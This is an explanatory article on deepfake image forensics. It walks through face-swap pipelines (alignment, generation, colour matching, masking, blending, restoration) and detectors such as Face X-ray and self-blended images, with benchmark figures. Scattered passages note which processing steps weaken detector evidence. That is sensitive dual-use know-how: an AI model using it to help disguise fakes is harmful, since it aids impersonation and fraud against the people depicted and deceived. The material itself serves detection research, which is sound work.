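# Image-processing pipelines in deepfake generation and detection

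## Deepfakes, digital images and the artefacts of processing

A deepfake is an image, video or sound recording that someone has altered or made from scratch with artificial intelligence, typically to impersonate a real person or to invent one. The word came into use in late 2017 on the forum site Reddit, where users were swapping celebrities' faces into existing videos. It now also covers portraits of people who don't exist and fully generated scenes.

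Every deepfake image or video frame goes through several processing steps. Software warps, generates, colour-matches and blends a face, or builds a whole picture from a small grid of numbers. Phones and websites then compress and resize the result. Each step leaves artefacts, which are measurable marks in the pixel values, visible or not. A detector is a program that uses these marks to score how likely an image is to be generated or manipulated.

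AI-generated images have become harder to identify by eye. In *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Das reports that US adults identified images from early versions of the commercial generator Midjourney about 71% of the time. For models released since 2025 the figure is 54%, while random guessing would give about 50% on an even mix of real and generated images.

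Other experiments give higher figures. Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, collected about 287,000 judgements from more than 12,500 players of an online quiz, who were right 62% of the time. In research led by Matthew Groh, summarised in Kellogg Insight's *Are We Any Good at Spotting AI Fakes?* (2025), people were right on about five images in six. Each group chose its own images and generators, so the three results do not show a trend. Das's comparison is the most relevant to current generators because it separates old generators from new ones, while the other two figures combine them.

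Training helps somewhat. *Generative AI literacy training improves intelligence analysts' discrimination* (2026) reports 2,544 judgements by 32 analysts, whose accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from a baseline of 72%. Most of the gain came on real photographs, which trained analysts mistook for fakes less often. Accuracy on these rose by 14.2 points, but with so few analysts the estimate is imprecise, and its 95% interval runs from 0.7 to 27.7 points.

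A program works on exact pixel values, so it can measure a difference of one brightness level out of 256, which is far too small for the eye to notice. Detection research has therefore concentrated on marks of that size.

### Two families of fake

Face manipulation usually keeps most of a real frame. *Face X-ray for More General Face Forgery Detection* (Li, Bao et al., 2019) describes a typical procedure of finding the face area, synthesising the desired face and blending it into the original image. The result is a composited face forgery, a real frame into which software has pasted a generated or altered face region. The hair, shoulders and background still come from the camera, whereas every pixel in a fully synthetic image comes from a generative model.

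Definitions of "deepfake" vary. *Deepfake Media Generation and Detection in the Generative AI Era* (Croitoru, Hîji and colleagues, 2024) includes both altered and wholly generated media. *Interpol review of detection of AI-generated image and video deepfakes, 2022-2025* (van Lierop, Najdenkoska and colleagues, 2026), which analysed more than 400 studies, distinguishes AI-generated deepfakes from the manipulation of existing media. Comparing claims about "deepfake detection" therefore requires checking which kind of media each claim covers, because a method built for one can miss the other almost entirely.

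A composite joins two images with different processing histories, so a detector can look for mismatches between them, such as a seam, a jump in noise level, or a difference in colour or sharpness. A fully synthetic image has only one processing history. Its noise and sharpness may be wrong for a photograph, but they are wrong in the same way everywhere, so a detector that compares a region with its surroundings finds no mismatch.

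In *Detecting Deepfakes with Self-Blended Images*, Shiohara and Yamasaki (2022) trained a detector on real faces and on "self-blended" versions of the same faces, made by slightly altering a copy of a photograph and blending it back into the original. On Celeb-DF, a set of face-swapped celebrity videos, the detector reached an AUROC of 93.18%. (AUROC is the chance that a random fake scores higher than a random real image; 50% is equivalent to guessing.) On 20,000 images made up of real portraits and faces generated entirely by StyleGAN, it reached 69.11%. Shiohara and Yamasaki attribute the lower score to their definition of a fake, which requires that someone manipulated either the face or the background.

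Li and colleagues had already acknowledged the same weakness in their method, which depends on a blending step and may fail without one. They considered this acceptable because, at the time, making a realistic fake of a real person against a chosen background required blending in practice. Text-to-image and text-to-video models have since made that assumption much less reliable.

Detectors can also miss generated content. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) examines inpainting, in which a generative model redraws one region of a photograph. Standard inpainting passes the whole picture through the model's decoder, which leaves faint traces even outside the redrawn region. When the experimenters restored the original pixels there, the detector Corvi2023 scored only 0.554 out of a possible 1, even though the generated content remained. A detector that relies on traces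 across the whole picture has little evidence to use when most of the photograph is unaltered, and face swaps pose much the same problem.

### What a camera does to a photograph

Photographs also contain artefacts, which a detector has to distinguish from those left by a generator. The first come from the sensor. Light arrives as individual photons, so the count at a pixel that receives N photons on average varies randomly by about √N. This variation is 1% at 10,000 photons and 10% at 100 photons, as in a dark corner of the image. The electronics add more noise when they read out the value.

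Part of the error is the same in every shot. Manufacturing leaves each pixel slightly more or less sensitive than its neighbours, and this fixed pattern bears the name photo-response non-uniformity, or PRNU. In the usual simplified model,

I = I₀ · (1 + K) + Θ

where I₀ is the light that a perfect sensor would record, K is the tiny sensitivity error of each pixel and Θ stands for all the random noise. To estimate K, an analyst takes many photographs from one camera, subtracts a denoised copy from each and combines what remains. That remainder is the residual of the image. Scene detail and random noise largely cancel out over many shots, and K survives as a fingerprint of the individual device.

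A generator's decoder removes this fingerprint because it weakens fine sensor noise. In the inpainting experiments, the correlation with the camera's PRNU disappeared once the autoencoder had rebuilt the photograph, but remained intact wherever the experimenters had copied the original pixels back. They also tried removing the decoder's noise and adding artificial noise with the statistics of a real sensor, though such noise need not contain the pattern of any particular camera. Corvi2023 still scored 0.833 on those images, compared with 0.554 when the original pixels were restored.

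Colour processing also leaves marks. A sensor pixel measures only brightness, so manufacturers cover the sensor with a mosaic of colour filters. They usually use the Bayer layout, in which half the pixels record green, a quarter red and a quarter blue. Demosaicing then estimates the two missing colours at each pixel from nearby measurements. In a 12-megapixel photograph, the sensor therefore measures 12 million colour values and software estimates the other 24 million.

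Estimating missing colour values leaves a trace in the image. Suppose the software uses a simple rule and estimates each missing green value as the average of its four green neighbours. If the noise in those neighbours is independent with variance σ², the noise in the estimate has variance σ²/4. Measured and estimated greens alternate like the squares of a chessboard, so the noise variance alternates too. Real cameras use more complex rules, but a periodic pattern of this kind remains.

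The camera then balances the colour channels so that white objects look white, suppresses noise, sharpens edges and applies a tone curve that sets the contrast. Finally it saves the image, usually as a JPEG, which compresses each block of 8 × 8 pixels separately and leaves a faint grid along the block borders. Li and colleagues point out that most of these marks are periodic or uniform across a picture, so a region that breaks the pattern is suspect.

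Neural networks now perform some of these steps. *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* (2026) describes Restore-Net, a single network that handles denoising, demosaicing and white balance together, and DeepFlexISP, which divides the work among three smaller networks. Such pipelines are approaching real-time speed on smartphones. Enhancement networks typically come last, enlarging images or brightening dark ones, and generative ones can add detail that was never in front of the lens. A genuine snapshot may therefore contain generated content, and so may the images labelled "real" in a detector's training data.

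### Reading an image by its frequencies

Many of these marks are too faint to find among the pixels and easy to find in the frequency spectrum, which describes how an image's energy divides between coarse and fine patterns. The standard tool is the Fourier transform. It rewrites a picture as a sum of waves, each a set of light and dark stripes with its own direction, spacing and strength. For an image M pixels wide and N high, with brightness f(x, y),

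F(u, v) = Σₓ Σᵧ f(x, y) · e^(−2πi(ux/M + vy/N))

Here, u and v are the numbers of wave cycles that fit across the image's width and height. The formula multiplies the image by one wave, pixel by pixel, and adds up the products. The total is large when the image contains stripes with that direction and spacing. The squared size |F(u, v)|² is the energy at that frequency. Skies and cheeks contribute mostly low frequencies, while hair and sensor noise contribute mostly high ones. The finest stripes that a pixel grid can hold repeat every two pixels.

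The Fourier transform lets a forensic analyst detect regular patterns too faint to see. For example, a ripple with an amplitude of one brightness level, repeated across a 512 × 512 image, is invisible under random noise five times as strong. In the transform, the noise spreads over all 262,144 frequencies while the ripple collects in two, where it is about fifty times the typical noise value. Regular patterns from demosaicing, JPEG blocks or a generator's upsampling (the enlargement of a coarse grid to a finer one) also appear as isolated bright points.

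For comparing whole sets of images, researchers often reduce the two-dimensional spectrum to a single curve, the radial power spectrum:

S(ρ) = average of |F(u, v)|² over all (u, v) with √(u² + v²) ≈ ρ

Here ρ is the distance from zero frequency in a square image, so S(ρ) gives the average energy at one fineness of detail, whatever its direction. For natural photographs the curve follows an approximate power law,

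S(ρ) ∝ ρ^(−α), with α usually near 2

On logarithmic axes, this power law is a straight line sloping downwards. With α = 2, doubling the frequency cuts the average energy to a quarter. The total energy between ρ and 2ρ is also the same for every ρ, because the number of frequencies on a ring grows in proportion to ρ. The usual explanation for the law is that natural scenes contain structure at every scale, from hillsides to leaves.

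The law holds for averages over many photographs. A single picture of fog or gravel can depart from it widely, and blur, sharpening or noise changes the high-frequency end of the curve, so an irregular spectrum alone is weak evidence against an image's authenticity. Averaging over direction can also hide isolated peaks. In a 256 × 256 image, the ring at ρ = 64 holds roughly 400 frequencies, so two peaks, each a hundred times stronger than its neighbours, raise the ring's average by only about half. Analysts therefore look at the full two-dimensional spectrum as well as the curve.

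The discrete cosine transform, or DCT, is a close relative that works with cosine patterns alone and yields ordinary real numbers. JPEG applies it to blocks of 8 × 8 pixels:

C(u, v) = ¼ · a(u) · a(v) · Σₓ Σᵧ f(x, y) · cos((2x+1)uπ/16) · cos((2y+1)vπ/16)

with a(0) = 1/√2 and a = 1 otherwise. Each block becomes 64 coefficients. C(0, 0) is eight times the block's average brightness, and the others measure ever finer patterns up to C(7, 7). JPEG saves space by rounding these coefficients, the fine ones most heavily. Because the DCT stays within a block, it also indicates where in the picture a frequency occurs, which the Fourier transform of a whole image does not readily show.

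### Four kinds of generator

*Image Generation Models* (Shirvani, 2026) traces how image generators developed. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks that improve by competing with each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image, normally by enlarging a small grid in stages, and the discriminator tries to tell the generator's images from real ones. StyleGAN is a GAN, as are many face-swapping tools.

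A diffusion model learns to remove noise. In training, software mixes a real image x₀ with random noise ε in a known proportion, xₜ = √āₜ · x₀ + √(1 − āₜ) · ε, where āₜ shrinks from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number t rises. The network learns to estimate the noise. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes it over many steps. Flow-matching models, a more recent variant, learn a path from noise to image that takes fewer steps.

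Running every diffusion step on a full-size image takes a lot of computation, so a latent diffusion model works on a compressed version. The encoder of a separate variational autoencoder (VAE) shrinks an image x to a small latent grid z, and its decoder rebuilds an approximation of x from z. The original Stable Diffusion reduces a 512 × 512 colour image from 786,432 numbers to a grid of 16,384. Diffusion takes place on that grid, and the decoder produces every pixel of the final image.

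Autoregressive generators build an image piece by piece, predicting each piece from the ones before it, as a language model does with text. The probability of the whole image is therefore the product p(x) = ∏ p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁). Early versions such as PixelCNN predicted single pixels. Later ones mostly predict tokens, which are entries in a learned codebook of image fragments, and a decoder then converts the finished grid of tokens into pixels.

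### Scoring a detector

A detector gives each image a score and labels the image fake if the score is above a decision threshold and real if it is below. Accuracy, the share of images labelled correctly, depends on the threshold and on the mix of real and fake images. If a detector catches 99% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of real photographs, then among 1,000 images of which ten are fake, it will flag about ten fakes and about ten real photographs. About half the images it flags are therefore real, even though its accuracy is 99%.

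AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It equals the share of fake–real pairs in which the fake has the higher score. If three fakes score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and three real images score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the fake scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 89%. AUROC and accuracy can differ sharply. If all fakes from a new generator score about 0.3 and all real images about 0.1, the AUROC is 100%, but a detector with a threshold of 0.5 classifies every image as real, and its accuracy on an even mix is 50%. A high AUROC shows that the scores separate the two classes, but not that a suitable threshold is known.

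Both measures are easy to inflate by testing a detector on the kind of fake it was trained on. Cross-generator testing uses fakes from generators absent from the training data. Li and colleagues ran the equivalent test for face manipulation on FaceForensics++, a collection of 1,000 original videos altered by four manipulation methods. They trained Xception, a standard image-classification network, on one method at a time and recorded its AUROC, in per cent, on all four.

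| Trained on | DeepFakes | Face2Face | FaceSwap | NeuralTextures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFakes | 99.38 | 75.05 | 49.13 | 80.39 |
| Face2Face | 87.56 | 99.53 | 65.23 | 65.90 |
| FaceSwap | 70.12 | 61.70 | 99.36 | 68.71 |
| NeuralTextures | 93.09 | 84.82 | 47.98 | 99.50 |

The network is nearly perfect on the manipulation method it was trained on. Across the twelve combinations with an unfamiliar method, its average is about 71%, and two of them are slightly worse than guessing. The real videos all come from the same collection, so the drop is probably due to the change of method, with the network having learned the marks of one tool. Li and colleagues suggest the same explanation.

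Croitoru and colleagues found large drops of this kind when they tested leading detectors on output from newer generators. According to van Lierop and colleagues, recent work on detection has focused on unseen generators and robustness to disturbances, but researchers use evaluation datasets so inconsistently that their methods are hard to compare. Two detectors with the same published AUROC may have been tested on fakes that differ greatly in difficulty.

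## How a face is swapped into a frame

*Generalizing Face Forgery Detection with High-frequency Features* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) divides the usual face-manipulation procedure into two stages. Software first creates a fake face, then corrects its colour, warps it back into position and blends it into the original frame. The first stage differs from tool to tool, and so do the textures it leaves, which may explain why a detector trained on one tool often misses the output of another. The second stage is similar in most tools, so its marks should be more useful for detecting fakes made with an unfamiliar tool.

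In a face swap, the source is the person whose face goes in, and the target is the image or video frame that receives it. The result should have the source's identity and keep the target's pose, expression, lighting and background.

### Finding and aligning the face

The chain starts with a full frame. One program finds the face, and another locates its landmarks, which are fixed points such as the corners of the eyes and the tip of the nose. Software then turns and scales the face into a standard position in a square crop, usually with an affine transform, which moves each point (x, y) to

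x′ = a·x + b·y + c
y′ = d·x + e·y + f

An affine transform has six parameters, which cover scaling, rotation, shear and shift. Each facial landmark supplies two equations, so three landmarks determine the transform exactly. Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues used the two eyes and the nose as landmarks when they made more than 100,000 face-swapped clips of paid actors (*The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset*, 2020).

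This step produces the crop and the six numbers, which the software needs again to put the face back. Its artefact is visible only in video, where the finished face jitters against the head if the landmark estimates shift by a pixel or two between frames.

### Generating the new face

A network takes the cropped face and generates a new one at a fixed size, regardless of how large the face is in the frame. *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the methods into five families, built on 3D face models, autoencoders, GANs, StyleGAN and diffusion models.

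The original deepfake method is an autoencoder trained for one pair of people. A single encoder E serves both, and each person has a separate decoder, D_s for the source and D_t for the target. In training, each decoder learns to rebuild its own person's face from the encoder's compact code. The encoder therefore tends to capture what the two have in common, such as pose and lighting, while each decoder stores one person's features. To make a swap, the software sends the target's face x_t through the source's decoder:

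swapped face = D_s(E(x_t))

DeepFaceLab is the best-known program of this kind. It can require tens of thousands of pictures of the two people, as Pirogov and Artemev (2025) note in *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, so it suits celebrities better than private individuals. Training takes about a day per pair on one graphics processor. Dolhansky and colleagues estimated that training every pair of the 857 people in their initial training set would take almost 1,000 processor-years. They trained 6,683 pairs instead, matching people who looked similar. In 2020 these autoencoders still gave better results over a wider range of videos than the GAN-based methods the team tried, although the autoencoders handled glasses and extreme poses poorly.

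Identity-injection models work on any face without new training. A face-recognition network reduces a photograph of the source to an identity vector, a list of numbers that changes little with pose or lighting. The swapping network encodes the target crop and inserts the identity vector into its inner layers. SimSwap, a widely used open model, does this with adaptive instance normalisation:

AdaIN(h, z) = σ_z · (h − μ_h) / σ_h + μ_z

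Here h is one channel of the network's internal representation of the target, with mean μ_h and standard deviation σ_h. The formula replaces both statistics with values computed from the identity vector z. The spatial layout of h stays the same, which helps preserve pose and expression. The network is trained to produce outputs that a recognition network rates as similar to the source.

According to Pirogov and Artemev, this is now the most widely adopted approach, particularly among fraudsters. SimSwap generates faces at 224 or 512 pixels, while Inswapper, a popular closed-source model from InsightFace, generates them at only 128. Naruniec, Helminger and colleagues reached megapixel resolution for film work in *High-Resolution Neural Face Swapping for Visual Effects* (2020), and the StyleGAN-based MegaFS did so from a single source photograph in 2021.

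Many diffusion-based methods swap faces by inpainting. The model redraws the face from noise, guided by the source's identity features and by landmarks. *VFace* (2026) describes REFace and DiffSwap this way and adds that most such methods handle each frame separately, which makes video unstable. Newer systems such as *DreamID-V* (2026), which uses a diffusion transformer, model video directly.

### Matching colour and light

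The generated face rarely has the colours of the target frame. A simple correction matches the mean and standard deviation of each colour channel:

I′ = (I − μ_new) · σ_target / σ_new + μ_target

This is the same operation as AdaIN, applied to pixels. It adjusts the whole face uniformly, so it can correct a face that is too pale but cannot move a shadow from one cheek to the other. It also scales the noise in the face by the same factor as the contrast.

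*Advancing High Fidelity Identity Swapping for Forgery Detection* (2020), which introduced the FaceShifter method, notes that a convincing face has to match the direction, intensity and colour of the light in the scene, and that simple blending handles this poorly. In the 2026 comparison by Li and colleagues, FSGAN and FaceShifter still produced visible skin-tone mismatches when the source and target came from different ethnic groups.

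### The mask and the return to the frame

A mask marks which pixels of the new face will replace the original. *OpenForensics* (2021) criticises the masks in earlier datasets, which were rectangles or rough outlines from the eyebrows to the lower lip. These masks covered the face incompletely or left visible boundaries. A mask that stops at the eyebrows can leave two pairs of eyebrows, one from each person. To avoid this, Dolhansky and colleagues extended the mask to include the forehead.

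The software then applies the inverse of the first transform to put the face back in its original position. The new pixels seldom line up with the pixels of the frame, so the software interpolates, computing each output pixel as a weighted average of nearby pixels in the new face. This smooths the face and leaves a faint regular pattern. When a 128-pixel face is enlarged to 400 pixels, for example, adjacent output pixels are 0.32 pixels apart in the small face. Every 25 output pixels span exactly eight pixels of the small face, so the weights repeat at that interval.

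Blending hides the edge of the swapped face. Alpha blending mixes the two images with a soft mask, while Poisson blending preserves the face's brightness changes and adjusts its overall level to fit the surroundings. Dolhansky and colleagues found that Poisson blending over the whole mask often gave an average of the two people, so they confined it to a narrow strip along the border. The centre of the face keeps the generator's pixels, and only the strip contains a mixture of the two images.

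### The missing band of detail

The fixed size of the generated face has a consequence that an analyst can calculate. A row of 128 pixels can hold at most 64 cycles of light and dark, because each cycle needs two pixels. Spread over 400 pixels, those 64 cycles give a maximum frequency of

0.5 × 128 / 400 = 0.16 cycles per pixel

The surrounding frame can contain detail up to 0.5 cycles per pixel, but above 0.16 the swapped-in face contains only weak interpolation artifacts.

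In two dimensions, the face can fill only (0.16 / 0.5)² of the available frequencies, or about 10%. If the face follows the power law for natural images with α = 2, the missing frequencies would hold only about a fifth of its variation, so the swap may look slightly soft to a viewer but not obviously wrong. Sensor noise, however, spreads roughly evenly over all frequencies, so the same limit would remove about nine-tenths of it. A detector that analyzes noise can therefore find a swap that looks fine to the eye.

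The amount of fine detail missing from a swapped face depends on the generator's resolution and the size of the face in the shot. If the face is 400 pixels wide in the frame, a 64-pixel generated face has no detail above 0.08 cycles per pixel and a 256-pixel face has none above 0.32, while a 512-pixel face is shrunk to fit and has no gap. A 128-pixel face also has no gap in a distant shot where the head is only 100 pixels wide. Low-resolution generators are therefore easiest to expose in close-ups.

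Li and Lyu (2018), in *Exposing DeepFake Videos By Detecting Face Warping Artifacts*, built a detector around this mismatch without training it on any deepfakes. They took 24,442 ordinary face images and made fake examples from some of them by blurring the face and warping it back into place. They tested several networks on videos of 32 people whose faces had been swapped at two resolutions. The best network, ResNet50, reached an AUROC of 99.9% on 64-pixel swaps and 93.2% on 128-pixel swaps. A weaker network, VGG16, fell from 84.6% to 57.4%. The drop fits the calculation, since a larger generated face leaves a smaller gap, but the test used a small set of early deepfakes. The method has less to detect when the generator's output is as large as the face in the frame.

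Luo and colleagues looked for the mismatch in noise instead, using high-pass filters that remove most of the scene and keep the fine residual. This residual continued evenly across the face in real photographs, but in manipulated ones it was visibly smoother or sharper in the face than around it, and the blending traces stood out. A network trained on the residual of one manipulation method also transferred better to other methods than one trained on colour images.

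### Sharpening, restoration and re-encoding

A simple sharpening filter improves a blurry face with very little computation, and Dolhansky and colleagues applied one to some of their clips. The filter amplifies existing detail but cannot restore missing frequencies. It usually exaggerates edges and strengthens noise.

Restoration networks turn a blurred face into a sharp one, but the input lacks the information needed to recover the original. Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards Robust Blind Face Restoration with Codebook Lookup Transformer* that infinitely many sharp faces could correspond to one degraded input. Their network, CodeFormer, chooses among them with a codebook of 1,024 entries learned from high-quality portraits. It divides a 512-pixel face into a 16 × 16 grid and predicts one entry for each cell, and a decoder turns the grid into a face. Each choice takes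 10 bits, so the grid describes the whole face in 2,560 bits, or 320 bytes. An adjustable link can also pass features of the blurred input to the decoder, which keeps the result closer to the original.

GFP-GAN gets its detail from a StyleGAN2 generator already trained on faces, which Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) connected to a clean-up network in *Towards Real-World Blind Face Restoration with Generative Facial Prior*. The blurred input selects a similar face in the generator, then adjusts some of the generator's internal features and leaves the rest unchanged. Newer restorers get detail from diffusion models instead, as in *Unlocking the Potential of Diffusion Priors in Blind Face Restoration* (2025).

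After restoration, the 400-pixel face can have detail all the way to 0.5 cycles per pixel. The skin pores and eyelashes in that band may belong to neither the source nor the target, so an examiner should not use them to identify anyone. Restoration removes the evidence used by detectors that rely on blur, but it may add evidence for detectors that recognise generated texture. Pirogov and Artemev's results are consistent with this. After restoration with the network GPEN, the self-blending detector's AUROC on SimSwap faces fell from 95.5% to 77.7%, while that of another detector, RECCE, rose from 56.7% to 69.4%.

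Finally, the software joins the frames into a video and compresses them. This affects the whole frame, but the background usually comes from footage that a camera or website has already compressed, whereas the generated face is new. Compression also weakens most of the finer marks described above.

### When only part of the face changes

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Deepfake Detection Based on Forgery-aware Layer Masking and Multi-artifact Subspace Decomposition*, distinguish face replacement from reenactment, which keeps the target's identity and transfers another person's expressions or movements to it. A 3D face model makes the difference easy to see. It writes the shape of a face as

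S = S̄ + B_id · α + B_exp · β

where S̄ is the average face, α describes the person's identity and β the expression, and the two B matrices turn those numbers into changes of shape. A swap replaces the target's α and keeps β, while expression transfer replaces β and keeps α.

Lip-sync changes even less, redrawing only the mouth area to match a new soundtrack. *Generating and Detecting Various Types of Fake Image and Audio Content* (2025) lists a tool that combines the lip-sync program Wav2Lip with GFP-GAN, so lip-sync can include the restoration step too.

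These partial changes leave a detector fewer altered pixels to examine. A 400 × 400 face occupies about 8% of a full-HD frame, and a mouth region of 160 × 100 pixels less than 1%. Comparing the face with reference photographs of the person also helps little, because the identity is genuine. The regions a detector relies on also depend on its training. Luo and colleagues trained a network on the expression-transfer method Face2Face and found that it relied mainly on the area around the mouth. On fakes from three other methods, it lost that focus and classified faces with visible artefacts as real.

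Some reenactment tools animate a still photograph and generate the whole head. One of these, Neural Talking Heads, tended to give different people similar-looking eyes when Dolhansky and colleagues tested it.

### Which designs still paste

Pair-specific autoencoders paste a generated face into a real frame, as do many GAN methods, which cut out the face region and blend it in. The survey by Li and colleagues shows a gradual move away from separate pasting. MegaFS still uses a face mask to preserve the target's background, StyleSwap predicts its own mask while generating the face, and FSALL builds the blending into the network, which reduces post-processing artefacts. A network that redraws its entire crop may leave no outline around the face. But if the crop is smaller than the frame, the software still has to paste it back, and the join moves to the edge of the crop.

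Latent diffusion further blurs the distinction between a composited face forgery and an image that a model has redrawn completely. As with other inpainted photographs, if the software keeps the model's full output, the surroundings carry decoder traces and there may be no seam. If the software copies the original pixels back into the surroundings, it removes those traces and restores the seam. The method's name alone therefore does not show which kind of image the software produced.

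### How well current methods work

Li and colleagues filmed 1,291 people in 4K for CASIA FaceSwapping, a benchmark for comparing methods on equal terms. They ran 14 publicly available methods on 10,000 pairs of videos. Some pairs were ordinary, some showed people from different ethnic groups, and some combined an ordinary video with one in which pose, expression or lighting varied.

ID retrieval is the share of swapped faces for which a recognition network picks the correct source person. Pose error is the distance between the estimated head poses of the swapped face and the target. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower values are better. The table shows eight of the methods, with pose error and FID measured on ordinary pairs.

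| Method | Family | ID retrieval, ordinary pairs | ID retrieval, varied pairs | Pose error | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InsightFace | GAN | 96.92% | 95.14% | 2.84 | 30.50 |
| FaceAdapter | Diffusion | 95.49% | 88.81% | 4.38 | 23.83 |
| HifiFace | 3D model | 93.37% | 83.57% | 3.59 | 20.40 |
| SimSwap | GAN | 90.00% | 81.50% | 2.14 | 21.75 |
| MegaFS | StyleGAN | 73.70% | 55.82% | 5.09 | 23.69 |
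| FaceDancer | GAN | 72.81% | 62.49% | 3.42 | 19.14 |
| FSGAN | GAN | 65.08% | 43.74% | 3.34 | 56.23 |
| DiffSwap | Diffusion | 15.64% | 14.38% | 3.67 | 96.55 |

A method's family is a poor guide to its quality, since one of the two diffusion methods ranks near the top and the other at the bottom. No method is best on every measure. Of these eight, InsightFace transfers identity best, SimSwap preserves pose best and FaceDancer has the lowest FID. A low pose error alone doesn't show that a swap is good, because a program that returned the target unchanged would have no pose error.

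The identity scores may favour identity-injection models, which train against a recognition network similar to the one that computes the scores. FID is a poor guide to forensic traces because it normally shrinks images to 299 pixels, which removes much of the fine detail a detector would examine. For nearly every method, FID was better on the varied pairs than on the ordinary ones, although identity transfer was usually worse, so FID scores are comparable only within one group of pairs.

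The benchmark includes only two diffusion methods, published in 2023 and 2024, and none of the newer video diffusion systems, so it probably understates what current methods can do. Several methods still distorted the mouth when pose, expression or lighting changed greatly, and CSCS and FSLSD left seams at the edge of the face.

### Artefacts and detectors, step by step

A single swap can carry several of these marks. Zhang and colleagues argue that a detector trained on all of them together tends to rely on the few that are easiest to learn. The table lists each step with the type of detector that uses its mark.

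| Step | Artefact | Type of detector |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and aligning the face | Face jitters against the head | Video detectors that compare frames |
| Generating the face | Texture typical of one generator; no detail above a fixed limit | Classifiers trained on known generators; frequency analysis |
| Matching colour and light | Skin tone or shading differs from the neck and forehead | Comparison of colour inside and outside the face |
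| Building the mask | Double eyebrows or a visible outline | Seam detectors |
| Warping back | Blur and a regular interpolation pattern | Warping detectors, such as that of Li and Lyu |
| Blending | Strip of mixed pixels between two noise patterns | Seam detectors; noise detectors, such as that of Luo and colleagues |
| Sharpening or restoring | Exaggerated edges, or invented skin detail | Sharpness comparison; classifiers for generated faces |
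| Re-encoding | Different compression histories in face and background | Compression analysis |

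## Finding the seam between a pasted face and its frame

Alpha blending, which most face-swapping tools use to join the new face to the frame, computes every output pixel as a weighted average of two images:

I = M · I_F + (1 − M) · I_B

I_F is the new face after warping, I_B is the original frame, and M is the mask, which gives each pixel a weight between 0 and 1. M is 1 inside the face, where only the new face shows, and 0 outside it, where the frame is unchanged. Along the outline, the weight falls gradually from 1 to 0. If a pixel there has a brightness of 120 in the face and 100 in the frame, and its weight is 0.5, the result is 110. The transition looks smooth to a viewer, but the averaging also changes the noise in a way that a program can measure.

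### The noise in a mixed pixel

Suppose that the face and the frame contain independent random noise with variances σ_F² and σ_B². Blending multiplies each noise value by its weight, and variance grows with the square of the multiplier. At weight m the result is therefore

variance = m² · σ_F² + (1 − m)² · σ_B²

Suppose the face and the frame have independent noise, each with a variance of 4. In the middle of the strip between them, where they are blended with equal weights, the noise variance is 0.25 · 4 + 0.25 · 4 = 2, so the seam is smoother than either side.

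Under ideal conditions this dip is easy to measure. The outline of a face 400 pixels wide and 500 pixels high is about 1,400 pixels long. A variance estimated from 1,400 independent noise values is typically off by about 4%, while the seam lowers the variance by 50%. In practice the analyst has to subtract the scene first, does not know where the outline runs, and often has a compressed file that retains little of the noise.

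Generated faces often contain less noise than camera frames. If the noise variance is 1 in the face and 4 in the frame, the lowest variance in the blended strip between them is 0.8, barely below the level inside the face. The main evidence is then the drop in variance from 4 to 1, together with any mismatch in sharpness or compression history.

### Face X-ray

In *Face X-ray for More General Face Forgery Detection*, Li, Bao and colleagues built a detector that draws the seam. They define the face X-ray of an image as a greyscale map B, where

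B = 4 · M · (1 − M)

The map B is 0 wherever only one image contributes and 1 where both contribute equally. A pasted face appears as a bright outline, and an untouched photograph gives a black map. If the noise in both layers has the same variance σ², the variance after blending is σ² · (1 − B/2), so B/2 is the fraction of the noise variance that blending removes.

The mask of a suspect image is unknown, so a network has to estimate B from the pixels. Training it required many images with known masks, which the team made by pasting real faces onto other real faces. For each photograph, their program finds the 100 faces with the most similar landmarks and picks one at random. It matches the two faces' average colour, draws a mask around the landmarks, distorts and blurs the mask, and blends the faces. A small second network then converts the estimated map into a probability that the image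 is a composite.

The detector was trained without any generated faces, but it reached AUROCs between 98.1% and 99.2% on the four manipulation methods in FaceForensics++. Xception had averaged about 71% on the other methods when trained on one of them. Most of the improvement came from the training images rather than the map, since Xception reached 95.9% overall when trained as an ordinary classifier on the same blends. Removing the mask distortion lowered the full method's score from 98.5% to 93.9%, probably because real tools paste regions of many shapes.

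The results were weaker elsewhere. The AUROC was 93.5% on a set of deepfakes released by Google, 74.8% on Celeb-DF and 71.2% on the Deepfake Detection Challenge data. On test images the team blended themselves, it was 99.5% for alpha blending and 94.6% for Poisson blending. Heavy compression of the FaceForensics++ videos reduced the AUROC to 61.6%.

### One photograph blended with itself

Pasting one person's face onto another can produce obvious mismatches, which teach a network little about good forgeries. Shiohara and Yamasaki avoided this by using a single photograph for both layers. Their method makes a self-blended image as follows:

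1. Take a real face and make two copies, a source and a target.
2. Pick one copy at random and slightly change its colours and sharpness.
3. Resize the source copy a little and shift it.
4. Draw a mask around the facial landmarks, bend its outline at random and blur it. In half of all cases, also reduce the mask to 25%, 50% or 75% of its strength.
5. Blend the source into the target with this mask. Label the result fake and the unblended target real.

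Step 5 uses the target, including any colour change from step 2, as the real example. A colour change alone therefore does not mark an image as fake, and the network has to detect a mismatch within the picture.

Step 3 matters partly because of the noise. Two copies of one photograph contain identical noise, and averaging identical values changes nothing. If ρ is the correlation between the noise in the two layers, the variance after blending is

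σ² · [m² + (1 − m)² + 2m(1 − m) · ρ]

which equals σ² when ρ is 1. After a shift or a change of size the noise values no longer line up, ρ falls and the dip returns. The experiments are consistent with this. Without resizing and shifting, the average AUROC over four test sets fell from 91.0% to 85.2%. However, step 3 also displaces facial features along the mask edge, so noise need not be the whole explanation.

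The most useful artifact differed between datasets. Removing the colour and sharpness changes lowered the AUROC on Celeb-DF from 93.2% to 70.7% but raised it from 84.8% to 88.3% on FFIW, a collection of videos showing several people. Self-blending also worked better than pasting one person's face onto another. With the same network, face pairs of the kind used for Face X-ray gave 69.4% on Celeb-DF, and a mixture of these pairs and self-blended images gave 89.4%.

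### FaceForensics++ as a training set

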